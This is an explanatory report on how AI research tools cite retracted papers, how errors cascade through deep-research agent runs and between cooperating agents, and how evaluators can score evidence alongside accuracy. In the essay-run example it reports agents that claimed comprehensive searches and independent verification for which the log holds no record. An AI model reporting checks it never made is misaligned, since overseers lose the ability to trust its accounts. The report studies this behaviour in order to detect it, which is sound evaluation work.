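The three tools at the bottom are the ones that companies market for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on databases that aren't updated often enough, though they couldn't establish the cause. Another likely reason is that a tool that reads only papers can't answer the last two questions, as SciSpace's reply to the librarians showed. In the Labenbacher preprint, OpenEvidence, which covers only medicine, got everything right for 2 of the 13 papers it could be tested on.

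Fifteen papers are too few to rank the tools. ChatGPT 5's score of 8 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The scores in the overview column are also higher for tools that search poorly, because a tool that never found the paper was counted as correct. When the researchers later tested newer versions of the tools on valid papers, they found the right paper up to 90% of the time, so missed papers probably explain only some of the good results.

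An experiment with stem cell papers shows how misleading such a count can be. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote one question for each of 93 retracted papers, asking which study had reached that paper's conclusion.

| Model | Used a retracted paper | Mentioned the retraction | Invented a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
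| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

DeepSeek avoided retracted papers by inventing almost all of its references, so an evaluator who counted only retracted papers would rank it first. ChatGPT used the most retracted papers, but the questions asked for those papers, so naming them was reasonable. It failed in the 28 answers that used a retracted paper without a warning.

### Why search sometimes fails

In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, compares how search-based tools handled two retracted papers from 2020. The first, a study of mentorship in science, had caused a public argument. Almost nobody had discussed the second, apart from one Retraction Watch post and a comment linking to it. Tay reports that ScholarQA described the criticism and retraction of the first paper but summarised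 the second without a warning. Its information about the first retraction probably came from later papers that discussed it.

Undermind, another research tool, did the opposite. It missed the famous retraction and caught the obscure one, because only the obscure paper's title included "RETRACTED" in its index. The deep research modes of OpenAI and Gemini caught both by finding the Retraction Watch post on the open web. Two papers are too few to show how often each tool fails, but they suggest that catching a retraction depends on whether the tool's sources contain the notice.

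Even when a tool had access to a retraction notice, its answer could omit the retraction. Scite's index listed the mentorship paper as retracted, but its assistant summarised the paper without saying so. When Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped in large letters across the page, ChatGPT with the o3 model, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM all summarised it without a warning. NotebookLM often missed the stamp unless Tay asked directly whether the paper was retracted.

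Models can use this information well when the question calls for it. Gracia showed five models the original and officially corrected versions of 59 passages from European Union laws and asked which version applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When the prompt dated each version and marked the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The test used laws instead of papers, and the label practically gave away the answer, but it shows that the models did poorly without labels because they lacked the information.

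Gracia asked which version was valid, while Tay mostly asked for a summary. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will pass on a warning in its input. Tay recommends that ordinary software, not the language model, mark each retracted source in the answer. For an uploaded PDF, the software would extract the paper's identifier and look up the paper's status, since the file may predate the retraction.

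### Tests of late-2026 tools

These results are old for a fast-moving field. Thelwall's 2026 study tested models from 2025, and Labenbacher and colleagues tested tools from the same year. No systematic test of the tools available in late 2026 appears to have been published by early December.

The most recent evidence is two examples from October in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026). McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste. ChatGPT recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most relevant study and called it peer-reviewed, without mentioning that its journal had retracted it in 2017. They also asked for a trustworthy article on how a protein called TIGIT regulates the immune response. ChatGPT's "one authoritative citation" was a 2015 paper that its journal had retracted in 2024 for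 falsified data.

These two examples show that the problem hasn't disappeared. They can't show how often it happens, because two is too few and people who study bad science are more likely to publish failures than successes. Both retractions were old enough that any tool that checked the Retraction Watch database would have found them.

### Retracted trials in human research

AI tools learned some of this from people. *Continued use of retracted papers* found that 94.6% of post-retraction citations to retracted biomedical papers did not mention the retraction. Gracia found that 53% of a random sample of retracted papers still received citations a year or more after retraction. The typical paper had only one such citation, but one paper received 637 of the 2,210.

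The effects are easiest to measure in *meta-analyses*, which combine the results of several trials into one estimate. A common method is a weighted average,

$$\text{pooled effect} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \times \text{effect}_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where the weight $w_i$ is larger for more precise trials. If three equally precise trials found that a malaria vaccine reduced severe cases by 60%, 16% and 10%, the simple average is about 29%. If the journal retracts the first trial, the average of the other two is 13%.

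Xu, Fan and colleagues identified 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found that 312 of them had gone into meta-analyses in 847 systematic reviews. They then recalculated 3,902 of the meta-analyses without the retracted trials.

| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect reversed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
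| Both | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

One meta-analysis compared two drugs for nausea after surgery. Across 19 trials, patients who took droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick than those who took granisetron. Journals had retracted 16 of those trials. In the remaining three, patients on droperidol were 6% less likely to feel sick, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

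About four in five meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance after retracted trials were removed, so a retracted trial usually doesn't overturn the conclusion. The risk is greatest when a meta-analysis has few trials. Removing any trial leaves less data, so removing sound trials would also have changed the significance of some results. The researchers didn't test this, so the 16.0% of meta-analyses that changed significance probably overstates the effect of bad data.

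Earlier results on the effect of removing retracted data differ widely. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one analysis in which removal made no significant difference and another in which it altered more than half of 22 meta-analyses.

The reviews whose conclusions were changed most by retracted trials later informed 157 guideline documents, though a guideline may cite such a review without relying on the affected result. The guideline on nausea after surgery, for example, did not use the affected comparison of droperidol and granisetron.

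More careful checking would have prevented only some of this. In 38% of the reviews, a journal had retracted at least one trial before the review came out, so the reviewers could have known. The other reviews came out before the retractions and needed a correction later, but according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

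If an AI assistant cites a meta-analysis that includes the retracted Okafor and Lind trial, a status check on the meta-analysis will correctly show no retraction. To find the retracted trial, the assistant would also have to check each trial in the meta-analysis.

### When a retracted paper belongs in the answer

Banning all citations of retracted papers would be too strict. A history of the claim that a vaccine causes autism has to cite Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which *The Lancet* retracted. If a user asks about a retracted paper by name, the assistant is most useful when it describes the paper's claims and explains that the journal retracted it.

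Researchers can also use a retracted study openly in their analysis. *Network meta-analysis of different preoperative hormone therapies for improving postoperative complications* names a trial that its journal retracted in 2022 and leaves it out of the main calculation, then includes it in a separate one to show how much the result would change.

A retraction doesn't always mean that the finding is false. Gracia counted the reasons given in the retraction notices for about 12,700 papers, some of which were retracted for several reasons. Errors or unreliable results were a reason in 27% of the notices, plagiarism in 11%, duplicate publication in 10%, and falsified or fabricated data in 7%. A plagiarised result may be sound, but the reader should get it from the original paper. An assistant therefore helps the reader more if it gives the reason for a retraction than if it only labels the paper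 as retracted.

Developers disagree about whether to hide retracted papers or show them with a warning. Scopus AI leaves them out, and Tay recommends hiding them by default, with a clearly marked option for people who need to see them. Labenbacher and colleagues would let research tools do either, but suggest that general chatbots show the paper and its status, because people may ask about the paper for historical reasons.

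Hiding retracted papers is safer when the user wants a summary of the evidence, since a warning can get lost between the index and the answer. But if an assistant silently drops the trial, a charity worker who remembers the 60% figure won't learn why it is missing and may go on using it. Silent removal also hides mistakes like OpenAlex's, whereas a visible warning on a valid paper gives someone a chance to correct the error. A tool could keep retracted papers out of its calculations and conclusions but list them separately with the reason.

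Developers could copy a procedure that good systematic reviews already use. Under the protocol for *School food environment interventions for health and sustainability*, a 2026 review, the reviewers will search MEDLINE, Embase and the Retraction Watch database for updates to every included study, and repeat the search shortly before publication. They will exclude retracted studies, use the corrected version where a journal has issued a correction, and decide case by case on expressions of concern.

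## How one unsupported claim spreads through a research task

An unsupported claim can spread through a research task in minutes, because each of an AI research assistant's many steps builds on notes from earlier ones. Retracted findings can similarly pass from one journal article to the next for years.

Suppose a charity asks an assistant how many hospital beds a malaria vaccine would free up.

1. An early search returns an extract that mentions a 60% reduction in malaria cases, without saying whether the cases were severe. The assistant notes that the vaccine may cut severe malaria by 60%.
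2. A few steps later, the assistant uses its notes to plan the next search, and the word "may" has dropped out. It now calculates hospital beds from a 60% reduction.
3. It searches for the savings from "a vaccine that cuts severe malaria by 60%". Pages containing that figure rank highly, and a trial that found 16% does not appear.
4. The report states that several sources confirm the 60% reduction.

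This is an *error cascade*, in which later steps treat an earlier unsupported claim as established. The guess in step 1 was reasonable. The harm began in step 2, when the assistant relied on it without checking. Someone who reads only the final report sees a figure with several citations and cannot tell that it began as a guess.

### A right answer and a false claim of verification

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real cascade that ended in a correct answer. The agent had to find the title of an essay that a history PhD student wrote in 2008 about a nineteenth-century war. According to the question, the essay thanked an academic who had studied on two continents. Its author later completed a PhD at the university where they had been an undergraduate, and in 2018 and 2019 gave seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad.

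The main agent started with the talks, the most distinctive clue, and delegated the search to a second agent. The second agent said it had searched comprehensively and named the historian Alexis Peri as the author of seven matching talks. But the log contains no searches or page visits by the second agent, and several of the talks it listed were not clearly about the siege.

The main agent accepted the count. It then added statements about Peri's education, the essay, its acknowledgments and the education of the academic thanked there, as if it had confirmed them all. The final report gave the correct title for the essay, which is about the Crimean War, and repeated the claim that the agent had independently verified the seven talks and every other clue.

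This run gets a perfect accuracy score, and Peri may well have given seven talks, but the log has no record of the check claimed in the report. The log might be missing some of the second agent's searches. Even then, the main agent would have been repeating that agent's report without verifying it independently.

The unsupported count didn't affect any later search in this run, but an unsupported guess did in another of Wang and colleagues' examples. The agent had to identify a snooker match from the players' scores, the year the losing player turned professional and the date the referee qualified. It picked the 2021 UK Championship final, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel, before checking the match against all the clues. It then looked up when Zhao had turned professional, although the clue was about the loser, and researched the same match's referee over several more steps. The agent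 never found the date it needed, and it still finished with the wrong match.

### Errors in 2,790 research runs

Wang and colleagues collected 2,790 *trajectories*, the recorded sequences of plans, searches, readings and claims that lead to an agent's answer. They took 465 difficult search questions from three existing benchmarks and ran each one with three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in each of two agent frameworks. Newer models have since replaced all three.

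The researchers divided each trajectory into *spans*, stretches of work with one immediate purpose, such as finding a candidate or checking a date. Two language models from different developers proposed spans that might contain errors. Two human experts from a pool of seven checked the proposals against the whole trajectory, added errors the models had missed and settled disagreements. Each of the seven spent more than 300 hours on this work.

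A span counted as an error if it introduced, relied on, amplified or finalised a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrected did not count by themselves. In the malaria example, step 1 would be acceptable and steps 2 to 4 would be errors.

| Trajectories | Share with at least one error |
|---|---|
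| All | 67.7% |
| Wrong final answer | 97.3% |
| Right final answer | 36.9% |

These figures imply that about half of all runs reached the right answer, including roughly a quarter of the runs with errors. A wrong answer is therefore a good sign that the run contained an error, but a right answer is much weaker evidence that the process was sound.

Evidence gaps were the most common type of error, but runs that contained them were less likely to fail than runs with certain rarer errors, such as omitting a check or sticking with an early candidate. A score based on final answers is therefore less likely to reveal evidence gaps than these rarer errors.

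Only 2.9% of the spans in which agents searched were errors, compared with 60.5% of those in which they chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which they wrote the final answer. The labelling rules explain part of this difference. An unsuccessful search does not count as an error, but a final answer that repeats an earlier unsupported claim does, so the rate for final answers includes errors that the agent first made much earlier.

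### Tracing claims with DRIFT

Wang and colleagues used these trajectories to build TELBench, a test with 1,000 trajectories that each contain at least one error. An automated auditor receives the question and the text of the spans, but not the correct answer, and has to identify the faulty spans. They also built an auditor, DRIFT, which follows claims through the trajectory instead of judging each span separately.

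DRIFT first lists the claims that matter to the answer. For each claim, it records where the agent introduced it, where the agent first relied on it, and in which later spans the agent reused it. In the malaria example, it would record that the agent introduced the 60% claim in step 1 and first relied on it in step 2.

DRIFT then looks for support in the trajectory and labels it direct, weak, missing or conflicting. An extract that mentions 60% without defining the cases would be weak support. Specialist checkers examine particular kinds of claim, such as calculations or a person's identity. Finally, DRIFT traces how the agent used each poorly supported claim. It marks a span as an error only if the agent committed to the claim there, reused it or put it in the answer, so it doesn't mark unsupported guesses that the agent abandoned.

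The main score, F1, combines *precision* (the share of flagged spans that are errors) with *recall* (the share of errors that the auditor flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An auditor that flags every span has perfect recall but low precision, so it cannot get a high F1 that way. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model, the results were:

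| Auditor | F1 | Found the first error |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole trajectory | 21.9 | 11.3% |
| Codex | 24.3 | 11.9% |
| Claude Code | 29.8 | 14.9% |
| DRIFT | 54.9 | 24.1% |

The researchers adapted Codex and Claude Code, two general-purpose coding agents, to the task. DRIFT used about 60% more text than a single reading but less than either agent, so its advantage over them did not come from reading more.

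DRIFT still missed the first error about three times in four. On the 400 hardest trajectories, it found the first error only 12% of the time, while picking a span at random from a typical 12-span trajectory would succeed about 8% of the time. First errors are hard to find because an agent's first reliance on a guess can look much like ordinary exploration. In the snooker run, most of the simpler auditors caught the confusion between winner and loser in the seventh span but missed the error in the first, where the agent settled on the wrong match.

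In the essay run, many of the simpler auditors reported no errors, while DRIFT flagged all three faulty spans when it ran on Claude or DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues suggest that the correct final answer influenced the simpler auditors. But those auditors had no answer key, so the agent's confident statements about verification may have misled them instead.

DRIFT checks claims only against what the trajectory contains, so it would miss a retraction that the agent never came across.

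### Four types of error in DeepHalluBench

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, use finer units than spans. They divide each trajectory into single claims and single planned actions, and the user's question into separate requirements. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, first appeared in January 2026, and they have since revised it. It distinguishes four types of error:

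- *Grounding* errors are claims that the sources don't support. A claim is fabricated if nothing the agent retrieved supports it, and misattributed if the cited source doesn't support it but another retrieved source does.
- *Noise-induced* errors occur when the agent retrieves relevant evidence and fails to use it.
- *Intent* errors occur when the agent misreads the question or neglects one of its requirements.
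- *Propagation* errors are planned actions that rest on an earlier fabricated claim, such as a search for the savings from an invented 60% reduction.

Zhan and colleagues tested five commercial research agents and an open-source one from Salesforce. The unused-evidence score runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Grok did not display its plans, so two of its rates are missing.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Unused-evidence score | Neglected requirements | Actions built on fabrications |
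|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

No agent did best on everything. OpenAI's agent had the fewest misattributions and neglected the fewest requirements, but it fabricated more than most. Salesforce's agent made good use of what it retrieved, perhaps because it retrieved less, but it had the highest rates of misattribution and neglected requirements.

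These rates are higher than a typical user would see, because Zhan and colleagues chose questions that provoke errors. They ran two other agents on about 320 candidate questions and kept the 75 with the worst average results. They then added 25 questions with no answer, made by changing a detail in answerable ones.

Measurement error could raise or lower the rates. The researchers reconstructed the commercial agents' trajectories from what the companies' websites displayed, so a claim might count as fabricated just because its source wasn't shown. They also instructed the model that judged the claims to treat ambiguous cases as supported, which could have the opposite effect.

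### Do early errors set off the later ones?

Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect" in which early errors make later ones more likely. That seems hard to reconcile with the last column of the table, where fewer than 2% of planned actions rest on earlier fabrications.

The 2% covers only planned actions, but the researchers measured the domino effect with a graph that also links claims to other claims. They connected two fabricated claims if a language model judged that the earlier one implied the later one. For example, if an agent invents a 60% reduction and then writes that the vaccine prevents more than half of severe cases, the graph links the two claims even if the agent never plans a search around them. Fabrications can therefore lead to many more false claims while redirecting few searches.

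A link doesn't prove that one error caused another. The agent might have misread the same page twice, or just restated its claim. Zhan and colleagues call the links "potential dependencies", which is fairer than "domino effect".

They also report that, for Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the trajectory. An even spread over the three thirds would put 33% there, so this looks like strong evidence that early errors are especially dangerous. But the start of a chain has to come before the rest of it. If two errors fall at random points in a run, the chance that the earlier one lies in the first third is

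$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 56\%$$

The reported figure is therefore close to what chance would produce if the errors were spread evenly and linked in pairs. It shows where chains begin, but it doesn't show that early steps are riskier than later ones.

A rate below 2% can still matter over a long run. In 20 trajectories the researchers checked by hand, agents planned about 155 actions on average. At Gemini's rate of 1.1%, a run of that length would include one or two actions based on a fabrication. One such action can lead the agent to research the wrong snooker match.

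### Early evidence as an anchor

A false claim does more damage if the agent pays less attention to later evidence. Zhan and colleagues found that agents used far fewer of the passages they retrieved late in a run than of those they retrieved early. The unused-evidence score tended to rise in later stages, even when the retrieved documents were more relevant. The researchers call this the "Anchor Effect" and suggest that agents stop taking in better information once they have a first set of findings.

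A more innocent explanation is that later searches often confirm details or fill small gaps, so an agent may need less from them. Giving agents the same documents in a different order would help separate the two explanations by showing whether their conclusions depend on which trial they read first.

The pattern doesn't seem to depend on one model. Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 inside the Salesforce agent and found almost the same use of early evidence, though they tested only 20 questions.

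They also found that agents prefer repeated information. Among the most relevant material, agents ignored 84% of the small groups of similar passages and 74% of the large ones. Part of this difference comes from the method, which counts a group as used if the agent used any passage in it, giving larger groups more chances to count. Any real preference for repetition would strengthen a cascade, because a search based on a false figure tends to return many pages that repeat it.

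### How small error rates add up

Even without cascades, long tasks turn small error rates into large ones. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of an error, close to the 2.9% that Wang and colleagues found for search spans. If the steps are independent, a run of 12 steps contains at least one error with probability

$$1 - (1-0.03)^{12} \approx 0.31$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and one error ruins the task, the number of steps an agent can complete with overall success rate *s* is

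$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% success rate, *H* is about 23 steps when *p* is 97% and about 69 steps when *p* is 99%. This increase of two percentage points in *p* triples the length of task the agent can handle.

The formula assumes that an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at the next. In a cascade it does. Suppose the chance of an error is 3% after a sound step but 60% after a faulty one, because the agent is now building on a false claim. (The 60% is an invented figure.) Over 12 steps:

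| | Independent errors | Cascading errors |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 31% | 31% |
| Average errors per run | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Average errors in a run that has any | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The two cases are identical until the first error occurs, so the share of runs with an error is the same in both. They differ in how much damage follows that error.

Cascades also make average error rates misleading. An evaluator who counted errors across all the steps of the cascading runs would find a rate of about 6.2% per step. Putting that rate into the formula for independent steps gives a 54% chance that a run contains at least one error, but the true share of such runs is 31%. The evaluator would overestimate how many runs contain errors and underestimate how many errors each affected run contains.

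Sinha and colleagues tested the independence assumption with a deliberately simple task. They gave the model a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time while the model kept a running total. They also edited the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at its hundredth turn. Larger models handled long records better but still made more errors when those records contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier mistakes *self-conditioning*.

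Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

That result offers only limited reassurance about research tasks, because Sinha and colleagues marked a step correct if the model added the new number properly, even when the total it started from was wrong. A model can therefore add correctly at every step after an error and still finish with a wrong total. A research agent can likewise reason well from a false 60% and reach a wrong number of hospital beds. It can't avoid this by ignoring its earlier findings, because it needs them to answer the question.

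### Snowballing within one answer

Before research agents became common, researchers had seen one error lead to others within a single answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions on which the models often stated a wrong answer first and then justified it with false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models therefore often had the knowledge to reject these claims, but still produced them to support an answer they had already given. The researchers named this *hallucination snowballing*.

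Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in July 2026 in long factual answers from small open-weight models. The measure compares the chance of an unsupported claim straight after another one with the chance after a supported claim:

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{P(\text{unsupported} \mid \text{previous claim unsupported})}{P(\text{unsupported} \mid \text{previous claim supported})}$$

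In the Qwen3 models, claims were more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of the two rates rose from 1.08 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, about 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one.

Some of this may reflect the subject rather than a cascade. A model that knows little about a person's childhood will probably make several false claims about it in a row, even if none causes the next. Chakrabarti limited this problem by using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. Chakrabarti also tested an intervention, which gives better evidence of causation. It used a stronger model to detect risky points just after an unsupported claim and adjusted the smaller model's word choice there.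 This prevented 21% to 60% of the unsupported claims that would have come next.

The paper concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but its figures don't support that in the ordinary sense of "reliable". On one test, the share of unsupported claims in the smallest Qwen3 model's answers rose from 63% at the start to about 72% at the end, a relative increase of 14%. The 32-billion-parameter model's share rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The larger model's share grew much faster proportionally but was still far lower at the end.

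### Cascades between cooperating agents

In the essay run, the unsupported count passed from one agent to another. Developers often divide research among several agents, hoping the agents will catch each other's mistakes. Experiments from 2026 have had conflicting results on whether they do.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced one false claim into a group of agents and counted how many came to state it or rely on it. They did not count mentions that rejected the claim. The final share of agents was between 82% and 100%, depending on how the agents were connected. It was highest when all messages went through one central agent.

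Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model like those for infectious diseases. If $s_j$ is the probability that agent *j* already holds the claim, and $\beta$ is the chance that an agent holding it convinces a neighbour in one round, then an agent that doesn't yet hold the claim adopts it with probability

$$1 - \prod_j (1 - \beta s_j)$$

When all the agents could talk to one another, the best fit for $\beta$ was 0.37. At that value, an agent with two neighbours that hold the claim would adopt it with probability $1 - 0.63^2$, or about 60%, in each round. The fitted chance that an agent would drop the claim was only 2.5% per round. With such a low rate of correction, even a claim that spreads slowly eventually reaches almost every agent. The researchers supplied the false claim, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents start such a cascade on their own.

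*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend when errors arose naturally. The study used chains of two or three agents, running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent read the question and all earlier answers, then tried to improve on them. In the chains of three, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

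The topics probably explain much of the disagreement. Jamshidi and colleagues asked about well-known subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, that were covered in every agent's training. An agent can use that training to correct a mistake about photosynthesis, but to find out how many talks a historian gave in 2018 and 2019, it has to look the number up or rely on the agent before it. Research tasks mostly involve facts that have to be looked up, so the results on well-known subjects are a poor guide to them.

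How a team checks its work also matters, though less than a widely quoted figure suggests. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. It reports that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator that checked the others' work. These numbers estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on how much text the agents produced, not how many more wrong answers they gave.

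Measured by failed tasks, a team's error rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. If a single agent fails on 40% of tasks, a team with 1.2 times that error rate fails on 48%. The independent agents also never saw one another's messages, so a false claim could not spread between them. Their errors reached the final answer because the software joined their outputs without comparing them.

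The effect of a coordinator depended heavily on the task. Coordinated teams scored 81% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where several agents could research different parts of a question at once. They scored 50% lower on a planning game in which each move depended on the one before.

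## How to design an evaluation that scores the evidence

No single test catches every kind of bad evidence, so an evaluator has to combine several.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Looks up each reference | Invented references | Real sources that don't back the claim |
| Support | Compares each claim with the cited passage | Misread and irrelevant sources | Retracted sources, unused sources, selective citation |
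| Retraction status | Looks up each paper in a retraction database | Papers that journals have withdrawn | Bad papers still in print, retracted trials inside a valid meta-analysis |
| Removal | Takes out one source and reruns the system | Sources with no influence, influence that the explanation omits | Facts that a second source repeats |
| Planting | Adds false, retracted or matching text | Uncritical use of sources, citations that follow matching words | Treatment of ordinary sources |
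| Fabricated data with answerable controls | Replaces real data with invented values | Answers prompted by the mere presence of data | Sources that the system invents itself |
| Trajectory audit | Follows each claim through the log | Unsupported steps behind a right answer | Anything outside the log |
| Scores split by evidence quality | Compares results for sound and bad sources | Accuracy lost to bad evidence | Bad evidence that cost no accuracy |

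The planting test also needs a control run with nothing planted. A tool such as DRIFT can do part of the trajectory audit. The split scores are a simple use of multicalibration.

Suppose the charity wants to test an AI system on 200 questions with known answers. The evaluator runs the system on all 200 and saves the answers, the cited passages and, where possible, the log. The first three tests need only this saved output, so they can cover every citation. Removal tests need many extra runs and trajectory audits need a lot of reading, so it is more realistic to run them on a random sample of perhaps 50 questions. Planting tests and fabricated-data tests change what the system sees, so they need separate questions that don't count towards accuracy. The evaluator can split the scores only once every answer has a label for its evidence.

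Whoever checks the sources shouldn't know which answers were right. A checker who knows that the regulator approved the vaccine may read an ambiguous trial too generously.

### Reporting answers and evidence together

Suppose the system gets 160 of the 200 answers right, an accuracy of 80%. The checks then show that 60 of those answers depend on a *decisive* source, one that the conclusion needs, that failed. Some of these sources don't exist, some don't support the claim, and journals had already retracted others.

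| | Decisive sources sound | A decisive source failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Only 100 of the 200 answers, or 50%, are both right and soundly supported. For anyone who plans to quote the evidence, that is the relevant figure rather than the 80%.

If the two totals are published separately, readers can't tell how often the system is both right and soundly sourced. This system is right 80% of the time and has sound sources 60% of the time, so the joint rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all the wrong answers had sound sources, to 60%, if none did. Averaging the two totals into a single score of 70% is worse, because a system that is right 60% of the time and has sound sources 80% of the time would get the same score.

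The other cells help locate problems. Twenty answers were wrong even though their sources were sound, so better citations would not have fixed them. Accuracy was 83% with sound sources and 75% with failed ones, but the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so the bad sources may not have reduced this system's accuracy.

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that answered questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, from their medical records. Reviewers rated whether the cited documents supported each answer fully, partly or not at all, separately from whether the answer was correct. When support fell short, they recorded whether the agent had failed to find the right document, had found it but not used it properly, or was looking for something the record didn't contain. However, the reviewers could see the reference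 answer while they rated the citations, which may have influenced their ratings.

The four-cell table doesn't suit forecasts, since a 70% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. Instead, the evaluator can report the share of forecasts with sound evidence, then the Brier score and calibration separately for the sound and unsound groups. In both cases, declined questions need their own row, because otherwise a system could raise its percentages by declining every question on which sources are hard to find.

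### Deciding which sources are decisive

In a long report that cites forty sources, a dead link to a definition of malaria matters much less than a retracted trial. For a factual conclusion, the evaluator can remove one source and check whether the rest still support the conclusion. If three sound trials each found a reduction of about 60%, the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them.

For a forecast, the question is how far the probability would move. The scheme that Cao and colleagues use, in which each piece of evidence multiplies the odds, gives a direct answer. Suppose the malaria forecast starts from even odds. The Okafor and Lind trial multiplies them by 3, and the regulator's record of approving similar vaccines multiplies them by 4/3:

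$$1 \times 3 \times \tfrac{4}{3} = 4, \qquad p = \frac{4}{1+4} = 80\%$$

Without the trial, the odds are 4/3 and the forecast is 57%. Without the regulator's record, the odds are 3 and the forecast is 75%. If the evaluator counts a source as decisive when removing it moves the forecast by at least 10 points, the trial is decisive and the record isn't.

Cao and colleagues' derivation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is known, but a news report about the trial is not independent of it. If the system gave the report its own multiplier of 3, the odds would rise to 12 and the forecast to 92%. Removing either source alone would lower the forecast to 80%, while removing both would lower it to 57%. The evaluator should therefore group sources that repeat the same finding and remove the whole group.

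The multipliers are the system's stated weights for each source, whereas a removal test measures the weights it actually used. The stated argument is the better basis for the joint table because readers will rely on it. If the stated and measured weights differ, the evaluator can report that separately as a failure of faithfulness.

The 10-point threshold is a judgment call. It should be larger than the system's variation between identical runs, and evaluators should choose it before they see the results.

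### The sufficiency test

Every source can pass its own check while the whole set still fails to justify an 80% forecast. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) makes the general point that a claim can be true even though the available evidence is too thin to settle it. A *sufficiency test* looks for this problem in forecasts. A second forecaster sees only the cited sources and tries to reach the same probability:

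1. The evaluator saves the cited passages as the first system saw them, without its reasoning or its forecast.
2. A second forecaster, with no access to search, gives a probability from the question alone.
3. It gives another probability after reading the cited passages.
4. The evaluator compares both probabilities with the original forecast.

For an original forecast of 80%, three results might look like this:

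| Question alone | With the cited sources | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 78% | The sources account for most of the forecast |
| 55% | 58% | The forecast depends on something the system didn't cite |
| 79% | 80% | The test is uninformative, because the reader didn't need the sources |

The third result is the reason for step 2. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found the same difficulty in experiments where one model predicts another's output from an explanation. On several datasets, the predicting model scored above 0.7 for agreement without seeing any explanation or any of the other model's earlier predictions, because it could guess most of the answers from the task itself.

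Over many questions, the evaluator can average the gaps between the two forecasters:

$$\text{contribution of sources} = \text{average}\,|p - r_{\text{question}}| - \text{average}\,|p - r_{\text{sources}}|$$

Here *p* is the original forecast and *r* is the second forecaster's probability. If the sources reduce the average gap from 20 points to 6, their contribution is 14 points.

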